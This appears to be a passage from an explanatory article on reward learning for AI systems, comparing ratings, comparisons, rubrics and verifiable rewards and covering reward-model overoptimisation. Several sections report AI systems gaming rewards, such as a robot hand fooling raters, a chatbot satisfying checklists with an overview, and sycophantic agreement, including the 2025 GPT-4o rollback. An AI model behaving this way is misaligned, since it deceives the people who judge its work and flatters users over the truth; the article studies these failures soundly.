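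Ratings had a less obvious advantage too. The ten bands were equally wide, so the distance between a 3 and a 4 was the same as between an 8 and a 9, and the reward model could safely treat the ratings as numbers. Human grades aren't guaranteed to be evenly spaced. The program also applied the same standard to every answer, whereas human raters can get tired, become stricter or judge an answer differently when they see it beside another one.

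The demonstrations and corrections came from agents trained on the true reward, which the learner was supposed to do without. These agents' knowledge of good behaviour was imperfect but much better than most teachers'. Their errors were random, so the experiment didn't test a teacher whose mistaken beliefs about the best behaviour lead to consistent errors.

The team compared equal numbers of answers, but the answers would take people very different amounts of time to give. At the three to five seconds that Christiano's contractors needed per question, 10,000 comparisons of short clips would take 8 to 14 hours. Ten thousand demonstrations of 50 steps would require half a million actions from an expert. A fair test for a designer with a fixed budget would give each kind of feedback the same amount of the teacher's time.

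It is also hard to define an equal amount of error across kinds of feedback. The program's mistaken comparisons mostly involved segments of similar quality. The team acknowledges that this may understate human error, because people also press the wrong key or misunderstand the task, and recommends taking error rates from experiments with people.

### Does a more accurate reward model produce a better agent?

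Training an agent is slow, so researchers often judge feedback by how well the resulting reward model predicts the true reward. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* found in the same experiments that this accuracy was only weakly related to how well the agent performed. For the four-legged robot, the predicted rewards correlated strongly with the true ones, but the agents did poorly. For a humanoid robot, the correlation was lower, particularly with demonstrations, yet the agents performed almost as well as the experts.

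Part of the explanation may be that, as Skalse and colleagues showed, moving reward from one step to another can leave the best policy unchanged, even though it lowers the correlation. Conversely, a model can be accurate on nearly all the test segments but wrong about the few situations that a new agent learns to seek out.

Demonstrations and corrections had the lowest correlations with the true reward, so a designer who chose feedback by correlation would have rejected the feedback that worked best for the swimmer.

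### Does it help to mix them?

If each kind of feedback has different weaknesses, a mixture might do better than any one of them. As evidence, Wirth cites *Learning Dynamic Robot-to-Human Object Handover from Human Feedback* (Kupcsik et al., 2016), in which combining comparisons with numeric scores improved the performance of a robot learning to hand objects to people. The experiment covered only one task, and later results are mixed.

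The simplest way to combine feedback is to train a reward model on each kind and average the predictions. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* reports that averaging all six kinds matched the best single kind for a running robot called HalfCheetah, but did no better than the average single kind for a two-legged walker. The paper also reports failures when models with less certain predictions were given less weight.

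Which types of feedback are combined may matter more. In preliminary tests on the running robot, corrections were the weakest type. Every pair without them did better than either type alone, and adding them to a mixture tended to make it worse. But the weak type changed from task to task, so a designer would need to know in advance which one it was.

For chatbots, the best evidence comes from HelpSteer2-Preference, because its ratings and comparisons cover the same answers. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained some 70-billion-parameter reward models on the ratings and others on the comparisons, then tested them on RewardBench.

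| What the reward model learned from | Score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Plain comparisons | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, with strong ones weighted more | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then plain comparisons | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |
| Written reasons for each comparison | 88.1 |

Ratings and weighted comparisons did about equally well. Plain and weighted comparisons differed by 1.2 points, which suggests that knowing how strong a preference is matters at least as much as whether people rate or compare. This agrees with the results on amounts of money in the previous section. However, the differences are small for a test of 2,985 pairs, and the team reports no margins of error.

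Training on ratings and then on weighted comparisons gave the best result of the six. The team attributes this to complementary information in the two datasets, such as preferences between equally rated answers. But the combined model also received more training than the others, and training on ratings and then on plain comparisons did no better than training on ratings alone.

Wirth points out that grades can be converted into comparisons. In these experiments, the team converted the helpfulness ratings this way, but models trained on the converted comparisons were noticeably weaker than models trained on comparisons people had made directly.

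The written reasons were the least useful. A model trained to explain its choice and then name the better answer scored 88.1, and one trained only to name the better answer scored 90.0. The training set had only about 6,800 pairs, and the annotators wrote their reasons without a fixed format, so a larger or more structured set might give a different result. These models were also trained to compare answers, while the models in the experiments on written criticism learned to improve their own.

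Finally, the team used their best reward model, a refined version of the combined one, to train a chatbot with two reinforcement learning algorithms. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model compares the chatbot's answers with another model's, the chatbot scored 55.7 before training, 58.6 after training with PPO and 85.0 after training with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm. Direct preference optimisation, which used the comparisons without a reward model, reached at most 52.9. Some of the gain with REINFORCE may come from the judging model favouring longer answers, since the REINFORCE answers were about a fifth longer than PPO's. But both algorithms used the same feedback and reward model, and the gap between their scores was far larger than any difference the team found between ratings and comparisons.

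## Do these alternatives cure the faults of numeric reward?

An agent can score well in an experiment with ratings or comparisons and still show the faults that made people look for alternatives to numeric reward. The four faults are that the agent exploits the reward, guidance gets mixed up with the goal, no finite penalty suits a catastrophe, and several objectives need weights. Comparisons spare the teacher from stating the weights, but as the two delivery programs showed, orderings alone may not reveal them.

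### Is a wrong order easier to mend than a wrong number?

Zap and colleagues argue that grades simplify the problem of reward hacking. Without numbers, an agent can exploit only a mistake in the order of the grades, and a designer can fix that order more easily than they can find the right numeric values.

The bicycle task supports their claim. Under the leaning penalty, a quick fall drew a smaller total penalty than a long ride because penalties add up over time. Each step could instead earn "good" for a lean of less than three degrees, "fair" for up to six and "bad" beyond that. An agent that compares shares of grades, as theirs does, has no reason to throw the bicycle over, because a steady ride earns only "good" while a fall also earns some "fair" and "bad".

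Replacing numbers with ranks would not stop the vacuum cleaner from covering dirt instead of removing it. Ranking "clean" above "dirty" is correct, but the robot's camera can't tell covered dirt from a clean floor, so covering the dirt earns "clean". To fix the ranking, the designer would have to add a low grade for covered dirt, which requires foreseeing the problem and finding a way to detect it. Advice also requires foresight, since a person has to realize the robot might cover the dirt before advising against it.

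A person who watches whole runs may notice a trick that nobody foresaw. Casper and colleagues accept that human feedback can reduce reward hacking compared with hand-written rewards, but the agent then learns to do what people approve of, which isn't always what is good. They cite a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. People judged it from flat images, and it learned to move into their line of sight to the object, which looked the same to them as grasping it. Even without a time limit, people in another study they cite missed over half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries.

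### Optimising a learned reward too hard

An agent can exploit its reward even when the teacher is careful, because it usually optimises a reward model that copies the teacher's judgement imperfectly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of the human. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers and always labelled the one it scored higher as the better answer. The team trained smaller reward models on these comparisons, then optimised answers for a small model's score and tracked the gold model's score.

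They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by picking the highest-scoring of n answers. If d is the square root of KL, the measure of how far the policy has moved from where it started, the gold score changed by

best of n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

where α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. Both curves rise and then fall. For the best of n answers, KL is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, picking the best of 6 answers gains about 0.74, the best of 150 gains 1, and the best of 22,000 gains only 0.75. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it also predicted the results for up to 60,000.

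Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A penalty for moving away from the starting model worked like stopping training early and didn't raise the peak gold score, although the team warned that this might depend on their settings.

Accuracy on ordinary answers does little to protect a reward model from being exploited. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that optimisation concentrates on answers whose scores are too high. Suppose a reward model greatly overrates one answer in 1,000. These errors hardly affect its accuracy on a test set, but a search for the highest-scoring of 10,000 answers will find about ten overrated ones and probably pick one of them.

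Training directly on preferences doesn't prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods with no separate reward model, with quality judged by GPT-4. Collecting fresh comparisons during training, as Christiano and colleagues did, helps only up to a point. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes an analysis in which repeatedly retraining the reward model slowed over-optimisation, but by less each round.

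How far a developer can safely optimise depends on how many comparisons there are. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√(the smaller of ln M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL that the developer allows. K should therefore grow with the logarithm of M. A smaller K wastes some of the data, and a larger one invites exploitation.

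They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). For their smallest reward model, √ln M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak score, against 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M. A plain ln M did almost as well, at 99.0 per cent, so the exact shape is less certain than the slow growth. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √ln M by only 40 per cent. More comparisons delay the point at which optimisation starts to do harm, but a great many more are needed.

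### When people approve of the wrong thing

In these experiments the gold model was right by definition. But if people consistently prefer wrong answers, a reward model that learns their preferences perfectly will prefer them too. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study answers that agree with a user's false belief, and prove that optimisation makes any trait more common if it is overrepresented among highly rewarded answers.

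Suppose a chatbot agrees with a user's mistake 30 per cent of the time, and the reward model scores agreement 1 point higher than correction. Rafailov and colleagues started from a formula for the best policy. Under that formula, the rate of agreement rises to 54 per cent when β is 1. Halving β, which lets the chatbot move further from the reference model, raises the rate to 76 per cent.

To see how often reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many questions that contained a user's mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set led to more agreement on those questions and less on the others, so the same optimisation can make a chatbot more honest when the feedback favours correction.

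OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, in effect a two-level grade. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

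A small group of users had tried the model before release and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the user results were good. It completed the release on 25 April and began to reverse it on 28 April. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

The case doesn't show how much harm the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did alone, because the update also changed how the model handled memory and recent data, and OpenAI's account doesn't separate the effects. Switching from ratings to comparisons wouldn't have been enough, though, because the trial before release already included side-by-side comparisons, made by the same people the model was flattering.

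### Does judging whole runs remove the need for guidance?

Rewarding only the finished task often gives the agent too little to learn from. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual alternative, a reward that rises as the agent gets closer to the goal. This guides the agent at every step, but sometimes in the wrong direction. If a river lies between the delivery robot and the door, a reward based on straight-line distance draws the robot to the riverbank and keeps it there, even if the bridge is behind it.

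Someone comparing whole runs doesn't have to define a distance. They can prefer a run that found the bridge to one that stopped at the bank, even though neither reached the door. Casper and colleagues therefore say human feedback makes reward shaping "natural and implicit".

But the algorithm then has to do the difficult part, which is credit assignment. In other methods that Wirth and colleagues review, the teacher does it by comparing the long-term prospects of states. The result is harder to reuse than a reward learned for single steps, which can transfer to another environment, because a state's prospects depend on the best policy in its particular environment.

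The conflict between goal and guidance can also reappear inside the reward model. Christiano's contractors favoured clips of the racing game that merely showed progress, and this helped the agent. But if a teacher always prefers the failed run that ended nearest the door, the robot may learn to wait outside it, because those preferences don't show whether being near the door is the goal or only a step towards it. Once the robot has made some deliveries, comparing them with near misses would show which.

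Grading whole runs leaves the algorithm with the same credit assignment problem, and grading single steps amounts to reward shaping with grades. Advice does better here because it keeps guidance separate from the goal, but only if the designer can write a reward that defines success correctly.

### Events to avoid at any cost

With grades, a designer can express a priority that no finite number can. Make "bad" the grade for accidents, and rank policies first by how rarely they earn it. The other grades count only when two policies tie. Policy 1 then beats policy 2 if

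P₁(bad) < P₂(bad), or P₁(bad) = P₂(bad) and P₁(good) > P₂(good)

Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order because it works like the order of words in a dictionary. The cautious policy, which never earns a "bad", now beats the hasty one no matter how many good deliveries the hasty one makes.

Zap and colleagues suggest something similar. They concede that grades can't include an infinite penalty, but say a designer can make a patient's death the lowest grade and use a policy that avoids this grade completely. Their own scoring rule doesn't always avoid the lowest grade, since it favoured the narrow street in the earlier example despite an accident one time in five. So besides making death the lowest grade, the designer needs a rule for comparing policies that gives priority to avoiding it.

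If avoiding accidents has absolute priority, and driving causes an accident once in ten million trips while staying in the depot never does, the robot will never leave the depot. A more practical rule excludes every policy whose risk of an accident exceeds some limit, such as one in a million, and picks the best of the rest. The designer has to choose a number again, but a limit on risk is easier to defend than a score of −60 for a death.

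Fitting a utility to comparisons loses the priority of avoiding accidents over making deliveries. Suppose the teacher always prefers a return to the depot to an accident. The Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between the two utilities widens, so the size of the gap depends on what limits it. If the designer adds half the square of the gap to the total loss, the gap that minimises the total is about 3.4 after 100 such answers and 7.2 after 10,000. If an on-time delivery has a utility 3 higher than a return to the depot, a robot that maximises average utility will set out even when the risk of an accident is as high as 47 per cent in the first case and 29 per cent in the second, though the teacher might have accepted no risk at all.

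Asking the teacher about gambles wouldn't solve this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions require the teacher to accept a small enough risk of an accident in exchange for a delivery. A teacher who rejects every such risk violates these conditions, so no finite utility function can describe that teacher's choices.

A designer can state the priority most directly with advice such as "never drive through the playground". But in the learning systems described earlier, experience can outweigh advice, so a designer who means "never" has to remove the action from the robot's options.

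### Why numeric reward is still in wide use

In mathematics and programming, numeric reward is easy to provide and hard to improve on. A program can compare an answer with the known solution, or run code against a set of tests, and return 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Researchers call this a verifiable reward, and *RUBAS* (2026) names mathematics and coding as tasks where it works well. Once the check exists, this reward needs no teacher, and there is no reward model for the agent to exploit. It also largely avoids the problem of arbitrary values, because with only two grades the designer usually has no values to choose.

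An agent can still exploit a poor check. If the tests use only three inputs, a program that memorises the three correct outputs will pass. Shapira and colleagues regard unwanted behaviour under such a reward as a mistake in the specification. The developer can add more tests, which is easier than changing what people like.

Most requests to a chatbot have no such check, so developers increasingly use rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt. In the method of Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a language model judges whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

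r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the criterion's weight. A verifiable reward is the special case with one criterion. Another model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, based on a reference answer, and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The team weighted these labels 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9.

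Suppose a parent asks about a child with a fever and a stiff neck:

| Criterion | Weight | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get urgent care | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Mentions meningitis | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Explains how to take a temperature | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Avoids recommending aspirin | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |

Both answers score 1.9/2.9, or 0.66, although the first leaves out what the parent most needs to know. The rubric makes the judgement easier to inspect, but it brings back the arbitrary values and loses the absolute priority. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole list and asking for a single mark from 1 to 10. This worked better overall, but nobody can see how the judge weighs the criteria.

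They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions in this second way, and it scored 35.9 per cent on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. A model trained on marks the judge gave without a rubric scored 23.9. One trained with rubrics written without the reference answers scored 32.0, so about a third of the gain came from the references. HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, which favours the method. On multiple-choice science questions, the relative gain over marks given without a rubric was at most 7 per cent.

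### Rubrics against preference-trained reward models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares rubrics directly with reward models trained on preferences. For each of 130,000 user instructions, a 72-billion-parameter model used answers of varying quality to write a weighted checklist based on the ways they could fail. The same model scored new answers on each item from 0 to 100, with small programs helping on items such as counting letters. The weighted average of these scores determined which of two answers was better, and a 7-billion-parameter chatbot learned from these pairs by direct preference optimisation.

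The other chatbots in the table were trained the same way, except that a different judge chose the better answer. Skywork and ArmoRM are reward models trained on preferences, and the "plain judge" is the 72-billion-parameter model without a checklist. The figures are percentages on two instruction-following tests. The strict version of IFEval scores each answer without tidying it first.

| Judge used in training | IFEval, loose | IFEval, strict | InFoBench |
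|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original chatbot) | 75.0 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| Skywork | 75.8 | 68.0 | 82.0 |
| ArmoRM | 73.8 | 70.2 | 83.5 |
| Plain judge | 73.0 | 68.9 | 76.1 |
| Checklist | 77.3 | 72.6 | 84.1 |

The comparison with the plain judge is the most informative because it shows that the gain came from the checklist, not the large model behind it. The checklist also improved the chatbot on the other three benchmarks in the study, which no other judge did. But these two tests consist of explicit requirements, which suit a checklist. On AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation, Skywork won by a large margin.

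The size of the judge matters too. *Open Rubric System* (2026) reports that its rubric-based judge, with 235 billion parameters, averaged 89.4 on four preference benchmarks, against 84.3 for the best openly available preference-trained reward model, which had 8 billion. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, the rubric system averaged 82.6.

Agents also exploit rubrics. In early experiments with the checklists, the chatbot sometimes wrote an overview of the answer it was supposed to give, which apparently satisfied the items. The team then required in every checklist that the answer address the request directly. A poor rubric can also be worse than none. In *C2* (2026), a reward model became less accurate when it used rubrics it had written itself.

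*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) points out that a fixed rubric may be incomplete from the start or go out of date as the agent's behaviour changes. Its method compares pairs of new answers during training and turns the differences into new criteria. This raised results by up to 8 percentage points over training with human-written rubrics alone.
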